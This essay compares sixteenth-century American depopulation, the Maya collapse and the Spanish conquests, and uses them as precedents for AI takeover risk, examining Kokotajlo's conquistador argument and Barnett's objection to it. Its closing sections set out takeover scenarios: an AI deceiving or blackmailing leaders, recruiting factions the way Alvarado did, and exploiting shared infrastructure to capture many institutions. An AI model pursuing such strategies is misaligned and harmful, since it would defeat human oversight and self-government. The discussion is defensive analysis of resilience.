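The population must also fail to recover between epidemics. If the four epidemics that each killed 44% were 20 years apart, and the population grew by 1% a year between them, about 18% would be left after the fourth instead of 10%, and faster growth would leave more. European populations recovered from their plagues, so an explanation of the American collapse must include what kept births low or deaths high between epidemics.

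### Germs or conquest

Koch and colleagues treat epidemics, worsened by war, slavery and famine, as the main cause of the collapse. Livi Bacci accepts that new diseases were the main cause across much of the continent, but he argues that historians have come to rely too heavily on them as an explanation. He thinks high population estimates encourage this. The larger the starting population, the more it seems that only disease could explain the collapse, because a few thousand Spaniards could not have killed tens of millions of people with swords or overwork.

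His best counterexample is Hispaniola, the Caribbean island where Columbus founded the first Spanish settlements. He estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 Taíno lived there in 1492. About 60,000 remained in 1508 and 26,000 in 1514, yet the first deadly epidemic in the surviving records is the smallpox of 1518–19. By then a third of the able-bodied men had been digging for gold for up to ten months a year. Children under 14 made up only 10% of the population in 1514, far too few to replace the adults. Two of the island's towns had only eight Taíno women for every ten men, probably because Spaniards had taken the others as concubines.

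Koch and colleagues date an outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497. Livi Bacci accepts that epidemics could have gone unrecorded, but finds it strange that no friar, official or settler mentioned one when so many of them wrote about the island's decline. These writers blamed the gold mines and the *encomienda*, a grant that gave a Spaniard the labour of a group of Indigenous people.

Livi Bacci also estimates how much of the Taíno's food the Spaniards took. In 1502 there were about 3,000 Spaniards and perhaps 150,000 Taíno, who grew only enough food for themselves. He assumes that a Spaniard consumed three times as much as a Taíno, so 9,000 Taíno had to feed the Spaniards. Another 12,000 worked in the mines, and 12,000 more had to feed them. Supporting all these people took the equivalent of 36% of what everyone else ate, which was ruinous.

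The same method gives a very different result for Mexico in 1570, where about 20,000 Europeans lived among 3.3 million Indigenous people. Feeding the Europeans would have taken less than 4% of everyone else's food, and Mexican farmers produced enough surplus to cover it. Livi Bacci concludes that Spanish consumption cannot explain the decline there and that epidemics might. His calculation for Mexico leaves out forced labour, but the contrast is large enough to show that Hispaniola is a poor guide to the mainland.

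His later article, *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (2006), adds the example of the Guaraní of Paraguay, who flourished despite repeated epidemics. For Peru, it identifies civil wars as the main cause of decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule. Newson considers deaths in battle minor compared with those from disease, but she agrees that Peru suffered more than Mexico because rival Spanish factions drew Andeans into their wars. War also killed people away from the battlefield, because armies took food and porters from the places they passed through.

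*Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2016) argues that scholars have widely exaggerated the effect of disease in North America. It emphasises war, enslavement, the seizure of land and forced removals, which helped to cause epidemics and made them deadlier. According to a publisher's description of the book, blaming germs "lets Europeans off the hook". That is a reason to examine the disease explanation carefully, but it is not evidence against it. Newson notes that some writers have played down disease to condemn colonial rule, while others have been reluctant to look beyond disease.

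The evidence suggests that epidemics caused many of the deaths, but that how the survivors lived decided whether a population recovered. In Mexico and Peru, losses near 90% are hard to explain without epidemics, because there were too few Spaniards to have caused them directly. But the case of the Guaraní shows that epidemics did not have to end in collapse, and the Taíno lost most of their population with little or no sign of an epidemic.

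### Identifying the diseases

The evidence about individual epidemics is uneven. Many sources describe Mexico's 1520 smallpox epidemic, which killed the Aztec ruler Cuitlahuac a few months after he succeeded Moctezuma, but the historian Francis Brooks argued that it was only "a mild attack". Robert McCaa re-examined the question in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994), and Koch and colleagues cite him for a death rate of 30–50%.

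The case for smallpox in Peru before Pizarro is much weaker. Most histories say that smallpox spread south ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and Newson counts this among the well-documented examples of a disease arriving before the invaders. But McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the evidence for any smallpox epidemic there before 1558 "thin and contradictory". It consists mostly of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which say clearly that the emperor had smallpox. Cook noticed that one chronicler variously mentions fevers, smallpox and measles. A 2004 conference paper on the website of the Interamerican Institute suggests bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes that can also cause fever and skin eruptions.

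What the Inca case is evidence of depends on which disease killed the emperor. His death left a disputed succession in either case. If the disease was smallpox, the Spaniards unknowingly helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If it was a local disease, Pizarro was simply lucky to arrive when he did.

Ancient DNA has not settled the matter. In July 2026, researchers announced the first smallpox genomes from the colonial Americas, recovered from a woman and a young man buried at Camarones 9, a cemetery in northern Chile. The virus belonged to an extinct lineage related to European strains, which confirms that Europeans brought it. But Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026) can only date the burials to sometime between the late fifteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so the two people could have died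 long after Pizarro landed. The team found no smallpox in 11 other people from the cemetery, though CIDRAP reports that poor preservation could have hidden it. The bioarchaeologist Khrystyne Tschinkel told CIDRAP it is odd that archaeologists have not found the bodies of the millions who supposedly died.

In Mexico, the worst epidemics may have come after 1520. The Aztecs' descendants called them *cocoliztli*, Nahuatl for "pestilence". *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519–20 and that the epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. These figures assume a large starting population, since the lowest estimates of that population for all of Mexico are only 4.5 to 6 million.

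Researchers led by Åshild Vågene found DNA from the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* in teeth from a Mexican cemetery that historical documents link to the epidemic of 1545–50, according to *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*. The DNA came from Paratyphi C, a type that causes a fever similar to typhoid. *A 3,000-year-old, basal S. enterica lineage from Bronze Age Xinjiang* notes that the same type was in Norway about 800 years ago, before Columbus, so Europeans could have brought it to the Americas. *Salmonella enterica from a soldier from the 1652 siege of Barcelona* reports the lineage in Spain a century after the Mexican epidemic.

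The finding shows that people in that cemetery had the infection, but not that it caused most of the deaths across Mexico. Acuna-Soto and colleagues had blamed a haemorrhagic fever native to Mexico, carried by rodents and made worse by extreme drought. The viruses that cause such fevers store their genes as RNA, so a search for DNA would miss them. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico*, from 2021, still describes the cause as unknown. If the native-fever theory is right, many of the deaths attributed to European germs had another cause, although Spanish rule could still have made the victims more vulnerable.

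### Forced labour and resettlement

Andean households had owed the Inca state turns of labour, and the Spaniards adapted this system, the *mita*. In the 1570s the viceroy Francisco de Toledo organised a draft that each year sent roughly one in seven adult men from a large part of the highlands to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Others went to the mercury mines at Huancavelica, where the dust and fumes were poisonous. Toledo also moved more than a million people from scattered hamlets into planned towns, where officials could tax them and priests could convert them. A similar resettlement programme began in Mexico in the 1590s.

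Both policies helped diseases spread. Newson explains that the new towns put people closer together and concentrated their waste, while the labour draft brought men together from many distant communities and then sent them home with any infections they had caught. Sixteenth-century observers in Ecuador noticed that people in dispersed settlements suffered less from epidemics.

The policies also reduced births, because men at the mines were away from their wives for months. Livi Bacci adds that moving people separated them from the relatives and neighbours who would have helped them through an illness or a bad harvest. These losses are less conspicuous than an epidemic, but they accumulate. A population that shrinks by 2.3% a year loses 90% of its people in a century, even without a catastrophe.

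Disease in turn made forced labour harder to bear. Suppose a district with 700 adult men had to send 100 of them each year. If an epidemic killed half the men and the quota stayed the same, the share of men drafted each year would double from one in seven to two in seven. Some would leave to escape the draft, and those who stayed would serve still more often. Officials revised quotas, but usually long after the population had fallen. Fewer workers also meant less food and less maintenance of canals and terraces. Within about fifteen years of the Spaniards' arrival in Cuzco, the chronicler Pedro Cieza de León saw heaps of rubbish along a paved river channel that the Incas had kept clean.

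The Spanish crown tried to limit the damage, partly because a shrinking workforce threatened Spanish incomes. Its New Laws of 1542 banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and regulated tribute and labour. Newson thinks such laws gave some protection, though colonists often broke them. Colonial governments still relied on forced labour. In 1607, about 15,000 Indigenous people worked for eleven months in terrible conditions on a drainage tunnel for Mexico City.

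### Who recovered

Losses differed greatly between regions. Newson cites a study of the central Andes in which the highlands had kept about 29% of their population by 1571, while the nearby coast had kept about 1.7%. She doubts that malaria or yellow fever, which are often blamed for the heavier losses in hot lowlands, can explain the early decline. The first clearly identifiable yellow fever epidemic in the Americas was in 1647–48, and malaria probably spread slowly, as the Spaniards brought in enslaved Africans to replace Indigenous workers who had already died.

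Recovery began at different times too. Ecuador's Indigenous population may have started to grow in the 1590s, although better record-keeping or migration could explain the increase. Mexico's began to recover in the 1620s and 1630s, but Peru's did not until after 1750. On Hispaniola, the Taíno no longer existed as separate communities by the mid-sixteenth century, though some had descendants with Spaniards and Africans.

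Population size explains part of the difference. In a large population, diseases could keep circulating among children, so most adults were immune and an outbreak no longer stopped all work. In a small, isolated community, the disease died out, a new generation grew up without immunity, and the next visitor could start another epidemic among adults. This helps explain why many small lowland peoples went on shrinking, but not why Peru took more than a century longer than Mexico. The continuing burden of the mita is a plausible reason, though the mountains, migration and mixed marriages complicate the comparison.

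### The kind of cause this was

The Spaniards chose to impose forced labour, but they did not intend the population collapse, which deprived them of workers and taxpayers, and they did not know how to stop the epidemics. Their resistance to smallpox came from childhood infection and had nothing to do with intelligence. The deaths also continued for generations after the Aztec and Inca rulers had lost power, so most of the deaths cannot have helped the Spaniards to win. As a precedent for AI, the collapse is mainly a warning about side effects. AI systems would not bring diseases of their own, but they might run industries that produce levels of heat or pollution that machines can tolerate and people cannot. This would require neither hostility nor a superior strategy. An engineered pathogen is a closer biological parallel, but the sixteenth century offers no evidence of how likely anyone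 is to release one. It does suggest that the death toll would depend partly on whether enough healthy people remained to nurse the sick and supply food and water. Governments can prepare for that whatever the source of the disease.

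## The Maya collapse before the Spanish and the long conquest after them

In the Classic Maya collapse, most of the great cities of the southern lowlands emptied between about 750 and 950. People often confuse this with the Spanish conquest, which came some six centuries later. No invading society caused the collapse, so it is not evidence of what a stronger newcomer does to a weaker people, but it does show how much a society can lose without such a newcomer.

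### What emptied the southern cities

The southern lowlands cover what is now northern Guatemala, Belize and neighbouring parts of Mexico and Honduras. Dozens of kingdoms shared the region, and their kings put up stone monuments carved with dates. The last dated monument at Copán is from 822 and the last at Tikal is from 869, which gives a rough idea of when each dynasty failed.

Lake Chichancanab, in the Yucatán peninsula to the north, preserves evidence of severe drought in the same period. When the lake shrinks, gypsum crystallises out of the water and traps some of it. Light water molecules evaporate faster than heavy ones, so the proportion of heavy molecules in the trapped water indicates how far the lake had dried out. Evans, Bauska and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of Drought During the Collapse of the Classic Maya Civilization*, measured this proportion and modelled the rainfall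 that would have produced it. They estimate that rainfall during the droughts averaged 47% less than today, with a likely range of 41% to 54%, and was as much as 70% lower at the worst times. The area now gets about 1,200 millimetres a year, so an average drought year would have had about 640. Droughts in the colonial period that caused famine and drove people from their homes left no gypsum in the lake, so the earlier ones were probably longer or more severe.

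The lake sediment is hard to date precisely, but a stalagmite from a cave in northwest Yucatán gives much better dates because it grew about a millimetre a year, in layers that researchers can count. James, Carolin and colleagues (2025), in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, took about a dozen samples from each layer, enough to tell the wet season from the dry one. Maya farmers planted just before the rains, so a failed wet season meant a failed harvest. The wet-season rains failed for three or more consecutive years on eight occasions between 871 and 1021. The longest of these droughts lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, give or take six years at either end. The longest drought in local records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten years.

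The cave record begins in 871, after the kings of Copán and Tikal had put up their last monuments, and it comes from the north. Evans and colleagues put the probability of drought between about 750 and 850 at more than 85%, but the lake they studied is also in the north. Drought is therefore a plausible cause of the southern collapse, but the best-dated droughts came too late to have started it.

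War had begun to destroy some southern kingdoms even earlier. The rulers of Dos Pilas lost their capital in 761, and the people who stayed pulled stone from its palaces to build defensive walls. About fifty years later, attackers burned the royal quarter of nearby Aguateca.

Drought and war could both have weakened the kings. Maya rulers performed rituals meant to bring rain and victory, and their subjects supported them with food and labour. A king whose rituals kept failing had less to offer in return. James and colleagues suggest that unpredictable rains undermined confidence in the rulers. Farmers who were used to clearing new fields every few years could also move away. Their departure would have left fewer people to maintain the reservoirs and defend the city, giving their neighbours a reason to follow. This account is hard to test because farmers left no written explanation of why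 they moved.

The Art Newspaper (2025) lists changing trade routes, civil unrest and disease among the other proposed causes. James told the newspaper that drought was "a part of the complex sociopolitical decline", a more modest claim than the popular story that drought ended Maya civilisation.

### Why some northern cities grew

Several northern cities grew while the southern cities emptied, although the north is drier. Drought alone would have produced the opposite pattern. Migrants from the south may have added to the northern population, and trade seems to have shifted from inland routes to coastal canoe routes, which favoured the north. Parts of the northern plain also had natural sinkholes that reached the groundwater.

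The northern cities also fared differently from each other. James and colleagues compare Uxmal, in the Puuc hills, with Chichén Itzá, about 130 kilometres to the east. The people of the Puuc had no permanent surface water, so they stored rain in reservoirs and cisterns. These stores got them through ordinary dry spells, but Uxmal's political system seems to have ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá also declined during the droughts, then recovered and flourished into the late 900s. Its rulers collected tribute from a large area, which may have softened the effect of a local crop failure, and the city may have traded maize for more durable goods from central Mexico. It declined again during a longer drought in the eleventh century. Archaeologists still dispute the dates at both cities, so the match with particular droughts could change.

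Some scholars reject the word "collapse" because of this variety. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they object that not all Maya cities fell and that people moved back into some that did. Farmers could also go on living around a city after it stopped putting up monuments. The objection is right about the Maya as a whole, but "collapse" is still a reasonable word for what happened to the southern kingdoms, because their dynasties ended, most of their people left or died, and no comparable cities replaced them.

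### Guatemala and Yucatán

By the 1520s the strongest Maya states were in the Guatemalan highlands. The Kaqchikel had broken away from the K'iche' in the 1470s and had been fighting them ever since. Restall and Asselbergs (2007), in *Invading Guatemala*, think both kingdoms sent envoys to Cortés in 1522 to learn about the Spaniards and perhaps gain an ally against the other.

Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, invaded in 1524. He had between 200 and 450 Spaniards, depending on the source, and at least 3,000 Nahuas, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico. After several defeats, the K'iche' invited him into their capital. Alvarado suspected a trap, seized their two kings and burned them alive. The Kaqchikel then sent warriors to help him, 400 according to their own chronicle and 4,000 according to Alvarado, and he used them against their neighbours. Within months, his demands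 for gold and labour had turned the Kaqchikel against him. They drove the Spaniards out of their capital and went on fighting until 1530.

Alvarado controlled so little when he left for Spain in 1526 that Restall and Asselbergs call his invasion a failure. His brother Jorge came back the next year with about 200 Spaniards and between 5,000 and 10,000 warriors from central Mexico, and had subdued most of the highlands by mid-1529.

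Yucatán took longer to conquer. Francisco de Montejo, another veteran of Cortés's expedition, landed there in 1527 with about 400 men. The peninsula had seventeen chiefdoms, according to Popular Archaeology's *The Endless Conquest of Yucatán*. At Aké in 1528 Montejo's men killed more than 1,200 Maya, and lords from the surrounding area hurried to swear loyalty. Under Spanish law, a lord's oath placed his whole district under the crown, but it often lasted only while soldiers were nearby. When Montejo returned to his base on the coast, many of the men he had left there were dead, and the Maya had wiped out a second garrison.

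In a second campaign, Montejo's son founded a town at Chichén Itzá and divided the local people among his soldiers as forced labourers. The Maya besieged the town in 1533. The Spaniards escaped at night, reportedly leaving behind a dog tied to a bell, with food just out of reach, so that the ringing would make the town seem occupied. Montejo's men had found very little gold in seven years, and when news of Pizarro's treasure arrived, many deserted for Peru. By early 1535 the Montejos had withdrawn from the peninsula.

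The younger Montejo returned in the early 1540s with 300 to 400 Spaniards. By then European diseases had swept through the peninsula. In January 1542 the lord of Maní, the most powerful province in the north, came to the Spanish camp at Mérida with food and an offer of friendship. His family, the Xiu, were enemies of the Cocom, who ruled the province of Sotuta. His example persuaded the western lords to submit.

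The eastern provinces revolted together in November 1546. The Franciscan friar Diego de Landa, whose sixteenth-century account appeared in English as *Yucatan Before and After the Conquest* (1937), wrote that rebels around Valladolid killed 17 Spaniards and 400 of their servants in one day. The rebels sent severed arms and feet around the country to rouse the other Maya, who would not join them. The Spaniards and their Maya allies put down the revolt within about four months.

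### The fall of Nojpetén

Many people who would not accept Spanish rule moved south into the rainforest of Petén, in today's northern Guatemala. The Itza had their island capital, Nojpetén, there, and other small independent groups lived around them. Cortés had passed through in 1525 without trying to conquer them.

Spanish officials and friars tried several times to win over or subdue the Itza, but mounted a major campaign only in the 1690s. The anthropologist Grant Jones describes the campaign in *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom* (1998). Soldiers and missionaries tried to negotiate a surrender, but the Itza ruler and his council refused. After more than two years of preparation, Spanish troops took the island of Nojpetén on 13 March 1697. Thousands of people had to move to mission towns, and a rebellion in 1704 came close to retaking the island. Other refuges fell with less fighting.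 In early 1695, Spaniards and their Maya allies occupied the forest town of Sac Balam without a battle, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

### Why the conquest took so long

The Maya held out for much longer than the Aztec capital, and the usual explanation is that they had no single ruler for the Spaniards to capture. Archaeology's *The Last Maya Kingdom* (2026) gives this as part of the reason, and EBSCO's article on the conquest of Yucatán draws the same contrast with Mexico. Pizarro seized Atahualpa in Peru and used his authority to keep the Inca armies from attacking. When Alvarado seized two K'iche' kings in Guatemala, he gained no control over the Kaqchikel or anyone else outside their kingdom.

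Yet Restall and Asselbergs list the division of the highlands among the reasons the Spaniards won. The Spaniards could attack one small kingdom at a time and recruit warriors from its enemies. The Spaniards' allies outnumbered them by at least ten to one and did most of the fighting. The Maya had no common identity that might have united them, since "Maya" meant nothing to the K'iche' or the Kaqchikel. The rebels of 1546 also lost because they were divided.

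A comparison of the conquests helps to separate the effect of divided authority from that of other causes:

| Region | Political authority | Terrain | Main conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | An empire over many cities | Open highland valleys | 1519–21 |
| Inca heartland | An empire in civil war | Mountains with good roads | 1532–33 |
| Vilcabamba | One small Inca state | Forested mountains | 1537–1572 |
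| Highland Guatemala | Several small kingdoms | Mountains | 1524–30 |
| Northern Yucatán | About seventeen provinces | Dry scrub with few rivers | 1527–47 |
| Petén | Several small groups, led by the Itza | Dense rainforest | 1525–1697 |

Divided authority was probably not the main reason some regions held out for so long. Highland Guatemala had no overall ruler but fell in about six years, while Vilcabamba, which had a single emperor, lasted 35. Vilcabamba and Petén were both forested and far from Spanish towns, and both had little to attract an army.

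The lack of gold also mattered. Montejo's second campaign collapsed when his men heard about Peru, and the Spaniards left Petén largely alone for most of the period before 1697. The Itza were therefore much less able to resist a determined attack than those 172 years suggest. Once a governor had assembled a large enough force, it took the island in a day.

Divided authority probably mattered mainly after the battles, because each province had to submit separately and could later withdraw its submission. People could also leave. *Conquests*, a chapter in an introductory book on the Maya, describes migration into the rainforest as a form of resistance and questions whether these protracted, incomplete invasions count as conquests. The Spaniards could defeat an army more easily than they could govern people who might be gone the following year. This would explain why the conquest of northern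 Yucatán took twenty years, but this form of resistance required empty land to escape to.

### The Maya after 1697

Maya society and Maya resistance outlasted Spanish rule. In 1847 Maya rebels in Yucatán began the Caste War, a revolt against the landowners and officials of Spanish descent who had taken much of their land. Within a year they captured most of the peninsula. They later lost much of it, but they kept an independent state in the eastern forest, using arms bought from traders in British Honduras, now Belize. The Mexican army did not occupy its capital until 1901.

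Guatemala's 2018 census counted 6.2 million Maya, about 42% of the country's population, and more live in Mexico, Belize and abroad. They speak about 30 Mayan languages. Many farmers in Yucatán still clear and burn their fields in the dry season as their ancestors did and, according to James and colleagues, still worry about unpredictable rain.

Accounts of a "vanished" or "lost" people are therefore wrong, and many Maya find them insulting. The Jakaltek Maya anthropologist Victor Montejo is among the scholars who have objected to accounts that cut living Maya off from the builders of the ancient cities. People believed to be extinct have difficulty claiming land or a say over their ancestors' remains. Restall's *Maya Conquistador* uses accounts by Maya nobles to show that some of them took part in the conquest and then rebuilt their own local governments under Spanish rule. Josuhé Lozada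 Toledo, an archaeologist who worked on the search for Sac Balam, described its people to a Mexican newspaper as "erased and exterminated from official history". He was praising their resistance, but the wording could mislead readers who don't know that millions of Maya are alive today.

The Maya were thus not completely subjugated. They still suffered terrible losses, and although they survived, most did not control their own government.

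### What this means for institutions facing AI

The Classic collapse shows the risk of blaming a society's failure on whoever was present at the time. If a new people had settled in the southern lowlands in 800, archaeologists might well have concluded that they drove the Maya out. The same doubt applies to regions where Neanderthals disappeared at about the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. It will also apply to AI, because AI systems will be in wide use when any government fails in the coming decades. But an AI could also benefit from a failure it did not cause. People who have lost faith in their leaders, as the subjects of the southern kings may have, could be more willing to let an AI govern them.

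The conquest raises the question of whether divided authority could protect people from an AI trying to take control. Today, authority would be divided among many governments, courts, armies and companies, each able to refuse an order and keep working on its own. An AI that deceived or blackmailed one president would then control at most one country.

A simple calculation shows what this could achieve. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of gaining control of any one institution, and there are 17 of them, as many as Yucatán had chiefdoms. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting all 17 at the first try is

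0.9^17 ≈ 0.17

If it can make three attempts on each, as the Montejos did in Yucatán, its chance of success with any one institution rises to 99.9%, and its chance of getting all of them to

0.999^17 ≈ 0.98

Division therefore greatly reduces the chance of a sudden takeover but does little against an opponent that can keep trying. The calculation leaves out anything people might do after the first attempt, such as shutting the AI down or warning each other. The chance to respond is the main benefit of delay, and it depends on people noticing the attempt and acting on it.

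The figures also assume that the institutions are independent. Each Maya province grew its own maize and stored its own water, so the fall of one did not cut off supplies to the next. Modern institutions share far more infrastructure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries that had no political connection with each other. In April 2025 an accidental failure in the electricity grid blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. If control of one system gave control of all 17 institutions, the AI's chance of taking them all at the first attempt would be 90% instead of 17%.

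Reliance on the same AI models could create a similar weakness. If most governments and companies took advice from models made by two or three firms, a hidden fault or unwanted aim in one model could affect a large share of them at once, even if they were formally independent of each other.

Sharing is difficult to cut back because it has advantages. A region short of electricity can draw on its neighbours through the grid, much as Chichén Itzá may have used tribute from other areas to survive droughts that ruined Uxmal. Complete self-sufficiency would protect people from a common failure but leave them exposed to local ones. It is better to keep the connections and make sure that essential services can run without them. Local generators, software from different suppliers, offline backups and staff who know how to work by hand can all help, though they cost money even in years when nothing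 goes wrong.

Divided authority also makes it harder to agree on a defence. An AI could offer one government help against another, as Alvarado did with the Kaqchikel. It could also negotiate with all of them at once, whereas Montejo could be in only one province at a time. If a dangerous system could run in any country, a single government could shelter it. The rebels of 1546 needed the other provinces to join them but had no agreement that committed them to do so. Governments could agree in advance on when they would disconnect a system and how they would help each other afterwards, while leaving each country able to act alone if the others were deceived.

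## Whether a small AI force could take over as the conquistadors did

An AI that tried to seize control of the world would probably start with little money, no territory and no army. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue that the combined strength of the world's governments is not enough protection against such an AI.

### Kokotajlo's argument

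Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. In one form of this view, which he later called "the China argument", China is far more capable than any one person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would also need to be vastly more capable than any person.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, gave three counterexamples from a single generation. Cortés overthrew the Aztecs, Pizarro overthrew the Incas, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. By Kokotajlo's account, all three won despite four handicaps:

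- They had a tiny share of the resources. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had.
- Their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not by much.
- They knew little about the places they were invading, Cortés least of all.
- They fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war with other Spaniards, and Albuquerque's rivals at home got him demoted.

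Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, and that a small AI might do the same in "mildly favorable circumstances". Three cases can show that something is possible but not how likely it is, and he wrote that they prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo attributed the victories to technology combined with cunning, and argued that technology alone was not enough. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, because although they would have known the country better, they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of conquest. He later suggested Japan as a comparison. When American warships arrived in 1853 to force the country to open its ports, the Japanese government had already heard about the expedition from the Dutch, and its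 leader stayed well away from the visitors. Japan gave way on trade but kept its independence.

But the thought experiment removes other advantages besides experience. Five hundred Tlaxcalans with steel swords would have had no ships bringing reinforcements, and other cities might have hesitated to ally with a neighbour they already distrusted.

A few months later, Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in a larger one. Cortés went from about 500 men to an army of perhaps 100,000, which takes fewer than eight doublings. An advantage just large enough to win the first few fights can therefore have enormous effects. This is the best part of the argument, and it fits the evidence that Indigenous allies did most of the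 fighting. But the process needs factions willing to join, and it has always stopped before any empire ruled the whole world, partly because distant peoples are hard to govern.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's claim that the technical lead was small is open to dispute. The military historian Bret Devereaux points out that horses, metal weapons and disciplined infantry had been used in Europe and Asia since ancient times, so even a Roman army would have had many of the same advantages in the Americas. If he is right, Cortés and Pizarro had a very large lead in weapons, and the argument that the lead was small depends mostly on Albuquerque. Some of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannon than he did, and neither an epidemic nor a civil war explains his success.

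Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. He took Goa, on India's west coast, in early 1510 with the help of a local privateer, lost it within months and recaptured it that November. In 1511 he took Malacca, which controlled the main sea route between India and China, and in 1515 he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

Albuquerque had not completed his plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo writes that he had. That year Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, so merchants could still send spices to Egypt without passing a Portuguese fort. An attack on Calicut in 1510 had also failed, and he was lucky to survive it.

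Albuquerque's advantage was modest overall but large at sea. Portuguese ships could carry heavy guns that most ships in the region were too lightly built to carry. He could therefore choose where to fight, and could supply a fort that had enemies on every landward side. His ships helped him little inland, where empires such as Vijayanagara and Safavid Persia were far too strong for him to conquer. His campaigns are a good precedent for controlling much of a society's trade from a few points, but a poor one for conquering the society. An AI with a similar advantage in computer networks might control whatever depends on them and very little else.

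### Whether disease did the work

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had overlooked the main cause of the conquests, which was disease. He argued that Old World diseases had wrecked the American states and that the Spaniards defeated what was left. He cited estimates that disease killed 90–95% of the population, and he pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century. If he is right, the conquests show the danger of pandemics but are little evidence of what a small force with a modest lead can do.

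Kokotajlo at first added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." But he also argued that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even a state that had lost 90% of its people would still have far outnumbered the Spaniards. If Cortés had faced 10,000 times his own numbers before the epidemic, he would still have faced 1,000 times his numbers afterwards. Barnett answered that a society that has lost 90% of its people is hardly a society any more, because nobody knows who is in command.

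They disagree about how fast power falls as population falls. One way to express this is to suppose that a state's power is proportional to its population raised to some power k. Kokotajlo's reply assumes that k is about 1, so that half the people have half the power. Barnett's implies a higher value. The share of its power that a state keeps would be:

| Share of people who die | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
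|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

With 90% dead and k at 3, odds of 10,000 to one shrink to ten to one, which a well-armed force might overcome without cunning. With 40% dead, they are still more than 2,000 to one. Barnett's objection holds only if power fell steeply as people died and losses were near 90% before the conquest, but losses reached 90% only after a century of epidemics and Spanish rule. The smallpox of 1520 killed perhaps 30–50% of the people it reached in Mexico, and it is uncertain whether smallpox had reached Peru when Pizarro arrived.

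There is also some evidence that power does not fall so steeply. The Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans, yet small bands of outsiders did not take over their kingdoms. In Tenochtitlan, smallpox killed the emperor Cuitlahuac, but his successor, Cuauhtemoc, organised a defence that held out for months. Smallpox also killed many of the Spaniards' allies. Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala before the disease arrived.

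But population is an incomplete measure, because one death can matter more than thousands of others. Huayna Capac's death, for example, led to the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo replied that civil wars are common anyway. That is true, but it is a reason to keep his caveat. Both American empires were deeply divided when the Spaniards attacked, whether or not disease was responsible.

Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat in a later note, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. He now thought Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%. One of the books was William Prescott's history of the two conquests, a heroic account from the 1840s that historians have spent decades correcting. Another was Charles Mann's *1493*, which Barnett had cited for the opposite view. Kokotajlo was probably right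 that disease was not the main cause of the first victories, but his evidence does not show that a small force could have beaten a united opponent.

### Attempts that failed

Kokotajlo chose three successes. He denied that the conquistadors had failed many times for each success, but Restall writes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. When asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He thought the Americas had no other major empires to conquer.

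Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that came to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. He lost touch with his ships and found neither gold nor enough food. Four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico.

Hernando de Soto's expedition is a better test, because he had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and 200 horses, a much stronger force than Pizarro's, and he repeatedly seized local chiefs to get food and porters. In October 1540 one of these captives, Tascalusa, led him to the town of Mabila, where warriors were hiding in the houses. The Spaniards fought their way out and burned the town, but they lost most of their supplies. De Soto died in 1542, and about half of his men reached Mexico the next year.

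De Soto had the technology, the experience and the method that had worked in Peru. But no chief in what is now the southeastern United States had authority over more than a small part of it, and the region had no imperial network of roads and storehouses to feed an army. So the outcome depended as much on the society under attack as on the attackers' advantages.

The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned about horses and Spanish tactics as Valdivia's servant. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler in 1572. Within a few years the Spaniards had abandoned their towns on the mainland south of the Biobío river, and in 1641 they accepted the river as a frontier. The Mapuche stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the late nineteenth century.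 They too had suffered severe epidemics, so disease did not guarantee a Spanish victory.

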